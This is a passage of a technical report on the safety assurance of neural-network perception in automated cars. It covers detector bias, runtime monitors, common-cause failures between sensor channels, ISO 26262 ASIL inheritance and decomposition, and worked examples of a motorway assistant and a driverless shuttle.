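| Light-skinned people | 6% | 9% | 49% | 85% |
| Dark-skinned people | 4% | 4% | 51% | 84% |

The detectors missed children more often than adults, but the size of the gap is less certain. The miss rate for the eight detectors together was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, but the night figures are based on only about 70 children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, whereas the general detectors here missed them nearly four times as often. Much of the gap may exist because children are smaller. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare children and adults of the same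 height in pixels.

The study's finding on skin tone changed between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and news outlets repeated the figure. The later version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports an average gap of 0.4 points in the opposite direction, which is not statistically significant. Three of the general detectors do show a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Both versions use the same number of people with skin-tone labels, so the reversal probably comes from how the team ran or scored the detectors.

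Other evidence still points towards a disadvantage for dark-skinned people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a separate study in which then-modern detectors recognised light-skinned people more reliably. One possible reason, according to Streetsblog USA, is that a widely used training set contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite a finding that precision was 2.8 per cent lower for darker-skinned people in low light. No general figure is currently reliable, so an auditor would have to measure the gap for the car's own detector.

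The specialised detectors did far worse than the general ones in every row, and worst in the two rows on skin tone, which come from a single American image dataset. The specialised detectors probably learned from a narrower range of streets, so a specialised pedestrian detector can lose more performance on unfamiliar roads than one trained to detect many kinds of object.

None of these results come from tests of a complete car. Waymo responded to the first version of the study by saying that its vehicles use more than cameras, according to Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color*. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should help at night, but a child is still a smaller target for it than an adult.

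### Which failures can the car notice?

A failure is much less dangerous if the car can notice it in time to slow down or hand over control. The three functions differ greatly in how easily the car can do this. The assessments below are inferred from how each function works, because none of the studies above measured this directly.

| | Lane keeping | Road user detection | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
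| Degraded input | Usually noticeable, because the fit becomes poor | Noticeable if the whole image is dark or blocked, but not for one missed person | As for detection, unless another sensor still registers the obstacle |
| Unfamiliar object | Unnoticed if a crack or seam passes for a line | Unnoticed if the detector draws no box | Unnoticed unless another sensor registers the obstacle |
| Unfamiliar arrangement | Unnoticed, because the wrong line fits well | Often unnoticed | Often unnoticed |

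Lane keeping copes best with new conditions because a marked road should always have a lane line, so if the software can't find one, something is wrong. But an empty list of pedestrians is the normal result on most roads, and it looks the same whether the road is empty or the detector has missed somebody.

This weakness carries over to collision avoidance. A driver notices false braking immediately, but may own a car for years without learning that its automatic emergency braking does not respond to people in reflective clothing.

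### Checking whether an input is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data. In one common method, a second network learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Engineers choose how large the difference must be for the car to react.

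That choice involves the same trade-off as a confidence threshold. As an invented example, suppose the check flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and 1 per cent of familiar ones, and that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. At ten images a second, an hour of driving produces about 34 correct alarms and 360 false ones. Stopping at every alarm would be impractical, so the software has to wait for several alarms or respond mildly, for instance by slowing down.

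SMIRK's safety cage is a check of this kind. In simulation it removed about 93 per cent of the false detections, but it also rejected many correct detections of the construction worker. It correctly identified his clothes as unfamiliar, but the system wrongly treated an unfamiliar object as one the car could ignore.

Ignoring an unfamiliar object in the lane may be defensible in an ordinary car, where the driver can still brake. A driverless car should slow down for such an object until another sensor has shown that the way is clear.

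The cage also checks only objects that the detector has found, so it has nothing to check if the detector draws no box around a person with reflective strips. Catching such a miss requires checking the whole image or using a sensor that detects solid obstacles without having to classify them.

### Staying out of difficult conditions

Manufacturers can also use the ODD to keep the function out of conditions in which it performs badly. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, expect every driving system to have some ODD limits, even at Level 5, and call for a clear classification of them. They also want specifications for how a car should reach a safe state after a failure.

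A function doesn't always have to switch off when it reaches a limit, because the car can sometimes slow down instead. If darkness cuts the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian from 40 to 20 metres, it can still stop in time by driving at no more than 56 km/h instead of 83, under the braking assumptions in the first section. This requires the developer to know the detection distance in the dark, which may depend on what the pedestrian is wearing, based on the evidence from the Honda and the Mazda.

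An operational design domain (ODD) works best for conditions that the car can measure before they cause an error, such as light, rain, speed and the type of road. Lane keeping benefits most, because the car can also measure the state of the lane markings, although misleading lines remain a problem. A manufacturer can exclude unlit roads from the ODD, but it can't exclude pedestrians in unusual clothing, because the car would have to detect them first.

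## Does evidence for one function count for another?

Testing a pedestrian detector in the dark, in rain and with child pedestrians is expensive, so a manufacturer would like to reuse the results. If the same detector also serves adaptive cruise control and lane changing, much of the testing for those functions might already be done.

Alagarswamy and colleagues call this transfer of evidence "generalizability". Collision avoidance got a high rating for it in the 2023 table, while lane keeping and road user detection got medium ratings.

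The team's criteria (shared sensors, shared perception components and a similar effect on planning or control) suggest reasons for the ratings. Collision avoidance uses the same sensors as many other functions, includes the road user detector, and acts on both brakes and steering. Road user detection shares sensors and perception components but doesn't control the car. Lane keeping does, but its lane detector has fewer other uses. These reasons don't explain every rating, since adaptive cruise control also detects vehicles and operates the brakes but is rated only medium.

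### Should a shared detector rate higher?

According to Alagarswamy and colleagues, a car typically has one common detector for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, which passes its bounding boxes to specialised classifiers. BSI describes lane and road user detection as a basis for functions such as lane keeping and obstacle avoidance. If the rating measured how many functions depend on a component, road user detection should be rated highest.

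But a function that depends on the detector inherits the detector's errors, whether or not the detector's test results count as evidence for that function. If many functions depend on the detector, that is a reason to test it more strictly, though one set of tests may still not be enough for all of them.

How much evidence carries over from one function to another depends on its type. The 2023 team estimated that adapting the requirements of their trial audit to another function would take "minor" work for the independence of the data sets and "major" work for worst-case performance. These ratings seem right. Once an auditor has confirmed that the developers kept test images out of the training data, the finding holds for every function that uses the network. For performance, the auditor needs a new pass mark and usually new tests.

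### Emergency braking and lane changing

Suppose a detector has passed all its tests for emergency braking in town, at up to 50 km/h. The manufacturer now wants to use it with a rear camera for automatic lane changes on a German motorway. The car is driving at 100 km/h behind a lorry, and another car is approaching in the next lane at 160 km/h. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The car may pull out only if the other driver can react within one second, brake gently at 3 metres per second squared, and end up no less than one second behind. With a closing speed $v_c$ of 16.7 metres per second and the car's own speed $v$ of 27.8, the gap has to be at least

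$$v_c \times 1 + \frac{v_c^2}{2 \times 3} + v \times 1 = 16.7 + 46.3 + 27.8 \approx 91 \text{ metres}.$$

In town, the detector had to find a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, but for the lane change it has to find a car more than 90 metres behind, where even a car looks small.

It also has to place that car accurately enough for the software to work out its speed. A 5 per cent error in the estimated distance is one metre at 20 metres, which hardly matters for braking, but 4.5 metres at 90 metres. If the software calculates the speed from two positions half a second apart and one of them is wrong by 4.5 metres, the speed is wrong by 9 metres per second. The software may then calculate a closing speed of 7.7 metres per second instead of 16.7 and accept a gap of 45 metres. Real tracking software uses more than two images, which reduces the error, but a test that only checks whether boxes overlap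 doesn't measure how much remains.

*The missing link* (2021) is a safety case for a perception component. If the component repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, the software can miscalculate the car's speed and turn left when it should wait. The safety case therefore limits how often a hazardous sequence of errors may occur, and relates this limit to error patterns in single images. The formula relating the two can differ between driving conditions, so a detector that meets the limit for one manoeuvre does not necessarily meet it for another.

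| | Emergency braking in town | Lane changing on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Where the detector has to look | Ahead | Behind, beside and ahead |
| Distance in the example | 25 metres | 91 metres |
| Result of a false detection | The car brakes hard for nothing | The car waits before changing lanes |
| Result of a missed detection | The driver may still brake | The car steers into another vehicle's path |
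| What the car does if in doubt | Leaves the braking to the driver | Stays in its lane |

The right confidence threshold also differs between functions. With a driver at the wheel, the risk of false braking is a good reason for a high threshold. In lane changing, a false detection causes a delay of a few seconds, so a low threshold makes more sense. Engineers can easily use two thresholds with one detector, and the miss rate measured at the higher threshold is an upper limit on the miss rate at the lower one under the same conditions. The false detection rate cannot be reused in this way, because lowering the threshold lets more false detections through.

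### One network with several outputs

A car saves computing power if it processes each image once instead of running a separate network for every task. In a multi-task network, a shared trunk turns the image into numbers that describe edges, shapes and surfaces. Several smaller parts, called heads, then use these numbers. One draws boxes around objects, another marks lane lines, and a third marks the free space the car could drive on.

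*AurigaNet* (2026), designed for the modest computers in driver assistance systems, has one trunk and three such heads. *An Exploratory Study of Frequency-Aware Task Weighting for YOLOv8-Based Unified Driving Perception* (2026) similarly adds lane and free-space heads to a standard object detector.

In training, all three tasks adjust the trunk together. In simplified form, each step changes the trunk's weights $\theta$ by

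$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \left( w_o \nabla L_o + w_l \nabla L_l + w_f \nabla L_f \right),$$

where $L_o$, $L_l$ and $L_f$ are the errors in objects, lanes and free space, $w$ is the importance the engineers give each task, and $\eta$ is the step size. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which an error grows fastest. If lanes and objects pull a weight in opposite directions, the stronger pull wins and the other task gets worse. Engineers call this negative transfer. *RMT-PPAD* (2025) adds a module to reduce it, which keeps the shared features but also extracts separate ones for each task.

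If the lane and object heads of a network share a trunk, retraining the network to recognise yellow roadworks lines can also change its pedestrian detection. The earlier test results for emergency braking then no longer apply, even though nobody meant to change that function. To avoid this, engineers can freeze the trunk and retrain only the lane head. The object head's output then stays exactly the same, so the earlier evidence for it still applies, but the lane head can use only features that the trunk has already learned.

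Even scores for the same task can be hard to compare across studies. *RMT-PPAD* points out that earlier studies used one width for lane lines in their training labels and another in their test labels. A network that had learned the training labels perfectly would have lost points in the test, so comparing its score with one from a study with matching labels would be misleading.

### One network from camera to steering

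End-to-end networks turn sensor data directly into a driving path or steering and braking commands. *Fail2Drive* (2026) describes research as moving from modular systems to end-to-end networks and then to models that also process language. Some research designs fall between modular and end-to-end systems, such as UniAD, which combines perception, prediction and planning in a single framework, according to *AurigaNet*. Carmakers publish few details of their networks, so it is hard to tell how many cars on the road use each design.

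A comparison in the driving simulator CARLA gives little support for the idea that evidence transfers best between functions in end-to-end systems, where the same network does everything. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four end-to-end research models when merging, changing lanes and crossing junctions. They designed each test so that a safe solution existed, and compared the results with those of four modular systems.

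Both the modular systems and the end-to-end models crashed and broke traffic rules, but only the end-to-end models also left the road or the assigned route. Three of the four end-to-end models and one of the modular systems never changed lanes, even when it was safe. Two of those end-to-end models, MILE and LMDrive, failed to change lanes even on an empty road.

The team also ran the four models through longer drives with staged hazards, where results for lane keeping and collision avoidance diverged. In three of four sets of drives, MILE hit a crossing pedestrian or cyclist in nearly half of the staged encounters. Some of these collisions were hard to avoid, because the simulated pedestrians and cyclists could run into the side of the car. LMDrive often failed to stay in its lane on sharp turns, but it had only one collision with a crossing pedestrian or cyclist in all four sets. It probably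 met fewer pedestrians, though, because it covered on average only 24 to 54 per cent of its route in three of the sets.

Evidence from one version of a task did not always hold for another version of the same task. InterFuser and MILE passed most of the difficult traffic light tests, which focused on the moment the lights change, but both drove through a steady red light in a simpler test. They may have passed the difficult tests only because driving on was usually correct. All four end-to-end models failed at least one test despite passing a harder version of it, while only one modular system did.

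These were research models tested in a simulator, and newer ones may do better. Still, an auditor would be unwise to accept a good lane-keeping record as evidence that a car driven by an end-to-end model brakes for pedestrians.

*Fail2Drive* measures how unfamiliar conditions affect such models. It pairs each familiar route with one that has the same location and traffic but a single change. If a model completes the familiar route and fails on the other, the change is the likely reason. But the result doesn't show whether the network failed to detect something or made a bad decision about it, and an auditor would need to know this to judge which other functions have the same weakness.

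### When two safeguards fail together

Shared parts also weaken a common argument for safety, which is that a second safeguard will catch the errors of the first. Take a camera and a radar, each with its own software and each able to trigger the brakes alone. Engineers call these two channels. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in

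$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

cases. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the misses have a cause that affects both channels. This is a common-cause failure. With $p$ for the miss rate of one channel and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the probability that both miss is

$$P = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2 = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 \approx 0.00005,$$

or about one in 20,000. That is roughly 50 times worse than the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third channel with the same weakness would leave the figure at one in 20,000.

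The calculation also assumes that either channel can trigger the brakes, so their false activations add up. If both have to agree, false activations become rare, but the car misses about one obstacle in 500, twice as many as a single channel would.

Mud on a lens affects only the camera, but some faults affect more than one sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software may freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. Poor calibration can shift the positions of objects even though each sensor appears healthy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues against combining all sensors in a single channel because they overlap but are not independent. It proposes separate channels, each able to drive the car safely without the other.

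*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It calculates that, without further assumptions, a manufacturer would have to check its system over more than a billion hours of driving, comparable to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It argues that approximate independence between sensors is enough to avoid checking that much driving. The probability of a joint error may then be higher than if the sensors were fully independent, but only by a limited factor, about 50 in the example above.

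The paper bases this on how sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras, while radar has trouble with irrelevant metal objects. In fog and snow, the camera may miss an object while the lidar registers one that isn't there. This difference helps, but the car still has to determine whether the lidar's object is real, in weather that keeps the camera from confirming it.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often neural networks fail together. They trained pairs of networks to classify small images of letters, animals and machines, and calculated the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both networks always fail together. For two equally good networks, the probability of a joint error is then approximately

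$$P \approx \rho p + p^2.$$

With the same training images, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. With separate training images, it fell to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for the other pictures. Using a different architecture made hardly any difference. If two road detectors each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses had a correlation of 0.58, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 1,700, so the second detector would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses.

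These networks were wrong on roughly 9 to 34 per cent of the images, so the correlations may not hold for a detector that rarely fails. Two networks that process the same kind of image are also less diverse than a camera and a radar. When the team imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different sides, the correlation fell further, but not enough to treat the networks as independent.

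The two networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images for which they were most confident. Some of those images may have had wrong labels. If the labels were correct, high confidence from both networks would not protect against a shared error.

It is also hard to prove that two channels are nearly independent. To show directly that a pair misses fewer than one obstacle in a million, engineers need about three million test cases without a joint miss. If they could assume independence, about 3,700 cases per channel would be enough. But showing that the correlation is low enough takes some 2.7 million cases by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, nearly as many as testing the pair directly. Engineers who split a strict ASIL between two channels therefore need technical reasons for treating them as independent, such as different physical principles and separate training data.

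Two network heads that share a trunk are clearly not independent channels. In the attack tests with openpilot, the Toyota's emergency braking should have stopped the car after it followed a false lane. If the same trunk served both lane keeping and emergency braking, whatever produced the false lane could also hide the obstacle beyond it.

### Components or behaviour

Given how poorly results transfer, a manufacturer can either assure each component for each use or concentrate on what the whole vehicle does.

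Component tests are good at finding rare weaknesses because engineers can run a detector on hundreds of thousands of images at little cost. In the SMIRK project, a breakdown of the image results could reveal the problem with the construction worker, even though the simulated car braked for him every time. Component tests also make it easier to see what needs fixing. Unlike braking results, image results still apply if a manufacturer moves the detector to a car with the same camera but weaker brakes.

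The argument for starting from the car's behaviour is that a component's errors matter only if they affect what the car does. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 images has failed if the one missed detection has no effect on safety.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), whose team includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, develop this position in detail in *What's Really Different with AI?* They argue that research and standards separate AI problems too sharply from other safety problems, since much of the difficulty comes from the unpredictable world outside the car. A hand-written program also has to deal with situations its developers did not foresee.

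In one example of a safety analysis, a pedestrian is hidden between parked cars. The analysis starts with the hazardous behaviour, following the lane too fast to stop, and sets the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. The engineers then find that their specification omits hidden areas from which a pedestrian could appear. They add the ability to respond to hidden road users and, if the car uses learned models, require training data in which people have labelled the hidden areas.

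Most of this analysis stays the same whether the car uses separate components or one end-to-end network. The analysis can also serve more than one function, because slowing down beside parked cars and braking for a pedestrian both follow from the same goal. The list of hazards and requirements transfers, but each system still needs evidence that it meets the requirements.

Nolte and colleagues don't claim that behaviour tests are enough. They accept that gaps in training data, large changes in output caused by small changes in input, and model opacity are problems specific to AI. They also acknowledge that engineers have no established way to derive component pass marks from vehicle safety goals. Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 are expected to connect the two, but the document gives no specific method.

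Based on the braking figures in the first section, a car travelling at 50 km/h has about 0.6 seconds to detect a pedestrian 25 metres ahead if it is to stop in time. Under the scene frequency and failure limit assumed in the section on audits, the detector is allowed to miss this deadline in at most one case in 10,000. Lane changing would set a different deadline and a different allowable failure rate for the same detector.

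But an end-to-end car may have no separate detector to apply these figures to, so engineers would have to demonstrate the one-in-10,000 rate with the whole vehicle, mostly in simulation.

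## How can the comparison decide where assurance must be strictest?

A manufacturer has limited engineers, test cars and track time, so it has to decide which components need the strictest assurance. The 2023 comparison rates ten functions in five categories, so it seems to offer a ready basis for this decision. The obvious shortcut is to turn the ratings into points and add them up.

### Why adding up the ratings goes wrong

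Suppose an upward arrow in the table counts 2 points, an "o" 1 point and a downward arrow 0. (This is only an illustration. Alagarswamy and colleagues did no such sum.)

| Function | Safety relevance | Audit effort | Attack | Resources | Transfer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign assistance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
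| Road user detection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Traffic sign assistance is the least critical of the four functions, but it comes first because the arrows measure how convenient each function was for the trial audit.

Reversing some of the arrows could make more points mean more danger, but the sum would still have two faults. A good rating in one category could cancel a bad one in another, so a function that can kill could drop down the list because it is cheap to rebuild in a laboratory. The point values are also arbitrary, and changing them can reverse the ranking. If the arrows are worth 4, 1 and 0 points, collision avoidance scores 10 and road user detection 8, but if the same arrows are worth 3, 2 and 0, the scores are 10 and 11.

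ISO 26262 also adds class numbers, but each step there represents a roughly tenfold change in risk, so the sum indicates the overall level of risk. No such factor relates the ease of an attack to the size of a neural network, so adding scores for the two does not measure risk.

### A procedure in five steps

It makes more sense to use each category for a different purpose. No standard prescribes the following procedure in this form, though the first two steps come from ISO 26262.

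1. Rate the harm from each way a function can fail, once with a supervising driver and once without. This sets the level of assurance.
2. Give each component the strictest level of any function that relies on it.
3. Where an attack is practicable, demand security evidence on top.
4. Where a learned model copes badly with new conditions, narrow the conditions in which the car may use it, or add monitoring.
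5. Where an auditor cannot establish the remaining risk, add a redundant channel or a simpler checker, or restrict the function's use. Never lower the level.

The resources needed for a laboratory copy drop out altogether. Transfer of evidence affects only how much testing a manufacturer can reuse.

The fifth step matters most in practice, because weaker requirements would save the most money on the functions that are hardest to audit. A manufacturer that spent its safety budget on the easiest functions first would test traffic sign recognition thoroughly but do very little testing of pedestrian detection.

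For the first step, a developer with enough data can go beyond ASIL letters. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system . In one of their examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The example's figures are illustrative. The scene occurs once in 50 hours, the car always crashes if it doesn't react, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the developer allows one death in a billion hours from this scene, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

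$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or once in two million encounters. The ISO 26262 classes for the same scene give only ASIL B, which sounds much milder.

The same calculation can show that a hazard needs no safeguard. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap in front of the car about six times per billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and one in ten of these crashes causes severe injuries, the risk is small enough to accept.

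In the third step, security engineers can build on the safety work, because safety and security risks often have the same cause. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) gives the example of slow processing, which is dangerous in itself and which an attacker may be able to make worse by overloading the perception software.

### Inheriting the strictest level

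Under ISO 26262, engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, such as preventing the car from leaving its lane. The hazard's ASIL applies to the goal and to every requirement derived from it, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018).

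Once a manufacturer connects a road user detector rated QM to emergency braking rated ASIL C, the detector must also meet ASIL C, even if its code hasn't changed.

Schildbach explains that programs on the same computer must also all meet the highest ASIL among them, unless the engineers can show freedom from interference. Freedom from interference means that a fault in one program can't make another fail in a way that violates a safety requirement. To achieve this, engineers can, for example, give each program its own protected memory and use a watchdog to check that every task runs in order and on time.

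Such measures help when two separate networks run on one chip. They do little for two heads that share a trunk, because both heads depend on the trunk's output. The trunk must therefore meet the stricter of the two heads' assurance levels.

### Splitting a strict requirement

Developing a large component to ASIL D is expensive and may be impossible. ISO 26262 therefore lets engineers split a requirement between two redundant parts with lower levels, which is called ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits:

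| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. This fits the rule of thumb that each letter stands for a factor of ten, because the failure probabilities of independent parts multiply.

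The parts must be sufficiently independent. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* distinguishes independence from freedom from interference, which only rules out one part's failure causing the other's. Independence also rules out a single cause making both parts fail, such as low sun that blinds two cameras at once. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) states that both parts keep the original ASIL if the engineers can't show independence.

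In research cited by Schildbach, independent teams writing the same program tended to make the same errors, so writing the software twice is not enough.

The second condition, which is harder for perception to meet, is that each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself. A camera that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 doesn't satisfy the requirement to detect pedestrians, and neither does a radar with the same miss rate, however different the two are. Werling and colleagues conclude that they could not lower the level of their individual sensor channels, even though the channels back each other up.

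Some companies apply the rules more loosely. D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013), drawing on their work on the standard, found in *ASIL Decomposition* that practice did not always match the standard's intent. One possible reason is that designers like to build a system from parts that already have an ASIL and then calculate the combined ASIL. An auditor who sees "B + B = D" in a safety case should ask whether each B part could do the job alone.

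Redundancy is still worth having, because it makes the car safer and reduces the testing needed. In another example, Werling and colleagues have a car brake when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. A single sensor can then neither cause false braking nor prevent necessary braking. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. After a cautious correction for the small sample, their miss rates are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the probability that at least two of them miss is

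$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Showing this by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

However, the calculation assumes that misses are independent. If 5 per cent of them had a shared cause, the rate would rise roughly tenfold, to about one in 9,000. Werling and colleagues give the realistic example of radar and lidar software both having trouble telling a stationary object from the background.

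### Monitors that watch the network

A runtime monitor checks a component while the car is driving. It can be much simpler than the component because detecting an error is often easier than working out the right answer.

Some monitors use the network's internal signals. *TRIM* (2026) tracks simple statistics of these signals in a lidar detector over several scans, since the detector may get gradually worse before it loses an object, for example when something slowly hides it. This predicted missed objects better than a similar monitor that used one scan at a time. But the study presents *TRIM* as a lightweight warning signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

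A network's internal signals can also look normal when it fails to detect a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore adds a second, general-purpose model and checks for disagreement between the two models' representations of the image. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one monitor to compare different perception models and another to flag unfamiliar scenes. Both monitors worked in a first, qualitative evaluation, but the automatic switch to a fallback path, which is what would protect the passengers, has not yet been validated.

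*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that a perception network failed 31 times in 100 difficult scenarios without any internal sign of trouble, and that the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. These results are good, but the sample is small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 79 to 99 per cent. The false alarm rate in normal scenarios could be as high as 3 per cent, which would be far too high for a car that brakes at every alarm.

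Even at the measured rate, the monitor misses about one failure in 15. By the rule of thumb, catching the rest is equivalent to an improvement of about one ASIL level, and only if the car can respond usefully in time.

With a driver at the wheel, it may be enough for the monitor to switch the function off and sound a warning. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 is tacitly based on the assumption that switching off is safe. In a driverless car, the monitor needs a fallback to switch to because there is no driver to take over.

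### Rules that limit the car

A safety envelope is a set of simple rules that the car may not break, whatever its neural networks calculate. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One of its rules sets the smallest safe distance to the vehicle ahead:

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

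Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and $\rho$ is the rear vehicle's response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front vehicle brakes at its maximum rate, $b_f$.

An engineer can check this rule line by line, but someone has to choose the values it uses. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If it can then count on braking at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 35 metres. If it can count on only 4, perhaps because the road is wet, the distance is 69 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep pulling into a gap that size, and the car has to drop back each time.

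*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports on a 2024 seminar where safety experts discussed this problem. They considered envelopes and diverse components the most promising ways to build learned parts into a safe system, but warned that monitors could restrict the system too much.

The distance rule also depends on the detected positions of other road users, so it can't flag a pedestrian the detector has missed. BMW's design reduces this weakness by running a separate distance check on the data from each sensor. The checks are simple, but in the example Werling and colleagues give, each one still relies on a neural network, trained on its own dataset, to track objects.

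Lane keeping has a better envelope because steering limits need no perception. In one example by Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system can't steer harder than a set limit, so the driver can always correct it. The limiter needs ASIL D, but it is a small piece of ordinary code. This is in effect the split into D and QM, with the limiter at D and the neural network at QM, since the limiter prevents violent steering even if the network misjudges the lane completely.

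Collision avoidance has no equally good limiter, because a rule against hard braking would also prevent the braking that saves a pedestrian.

### A supervised motorway assistant

Consider a Level 2 assistant for motorways that keeps the car in its lane and brakes for vehicles ahead, at up to 130 km/h. It has a front camera, a radar and a camera that watches the driver. One network with a shared trunk finds both lanes and road users. (Both this case and the next are invented, and the ratings are illustrative where no published analysis is named.)

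In the first step, steering too much gets ASIL D, as in the lane-centring assessment by Becker and colleagues. Steering too little gets B if the driver is attentive and D if not. Werling and colleagues say that a gentle drift out of the lane usually gets only QM, because the driver can handle it. The stricter B seems the better choice until the manufacturer has evidence of how its customers behave. Missing a vehicle ahead also gets B if the driver is attentive, and false braking gets C, the upper end of the SAE guidance.

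Both B ratings depend on the camera that watches the driver. The camera's exact level is debatable, but the manufacturer can't treat the camera as a comfort feature.

In the second step, the steering limiter takes on the ASIL D requirement to prevent excessive steering, which leaves the network's lane head with ASIL B. The object head has ASIL C because it could cause false braking. The trunk that both heads share therefore needs ASIL C, the higher of the two levels.

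The third step adds attack tests on a car that steers and brakes itself. These should include false lane lines made of paint or light, and phantom images projected onto the road. The fourth step deals mainly with roadworks. The assistant could hand control to the driver before every construction zone marked on its map, and a monitor could check for yellow lines where the map shows none.

The fifth step adds little to lane keeping. Werling and colleagues give one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate for a system with a steering limiter. Showing that a system meets this rate takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a failure, which 30 test cars can complete in a few weeks. False braking takes longer to test because the acceptable rate is much lower, but the manufacturer can run the software in customers' cars without access to the brakes and count how often it would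 have braked unnecessarily.

The strictest assurance in this car therefore goes to a few hundred lines of ordinary code that limit the steering. Among the learned parts, the object detector ranks highest because a false detection can make the car brake unnecessarily.

### A driverless urban shuttle

Another example is a Level 4 shuttle with no attendant on board that carries passengers, some of them standing, along a fixed route through a town at up to 30 km/h.

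Failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal (S3), pedestrians are always around the shuttle (E4), and nobody on board can brake (C3), so this hazard is rated ASIL D. Steering too much and steering too little are also both rated ASIL D, as in the lane-centring assessment. For false braking, the bus study's ASIL C rating seems right for the shuttle too, because some of its passengers also stand.

Road user detection must meet ASIL D because that is the rating for missing a pedestrian. The developer can't split this requirement between camera, radar and lidar, because none of them meets it alone. All three channels need ASIL D measures against ordinary faults, and the complete system also needs a limit on missed pedestrians. Under the one-in-10,000 limit assumed in the section on audits, the three-sensor example passes comfortably if the misses are independent, but fails if 5 per cent of them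 share a cause. The most valuable test is therefore for shared causes, for example by recording every pedestrian that two sensors miss together.

The good record of the manufacturer's motorway assistant is unlikely to justify reusing its detector. ISO 26262 has an exception for components proven in use, but according to Schildbach, it requires an incident rate below one in a billion hours for ASIL D. Few fleets have driven a billion hours, and a motorway record contains hardly any pedestrians and leaves out most of the misses that a driver made up for.

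The shuttle's fixed route helps an attacker, because the shuttle passes the same spot many times a day. Someone could prepare a pattern for one bend and try it until it works. The route also helps the defence, since the operator can survey it precisely and compare the lane the camera finds with the map. That comparison depends on knowing the shuttle's position, so the security tests should cover a falsified position as well as obstacles hidden from the lidar.

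The operator can keep the shuttle in the depot when it snows and have the town light every street on the route. The shuttle should also slow down for any solid object near its path, even one the network doesn't recognise.

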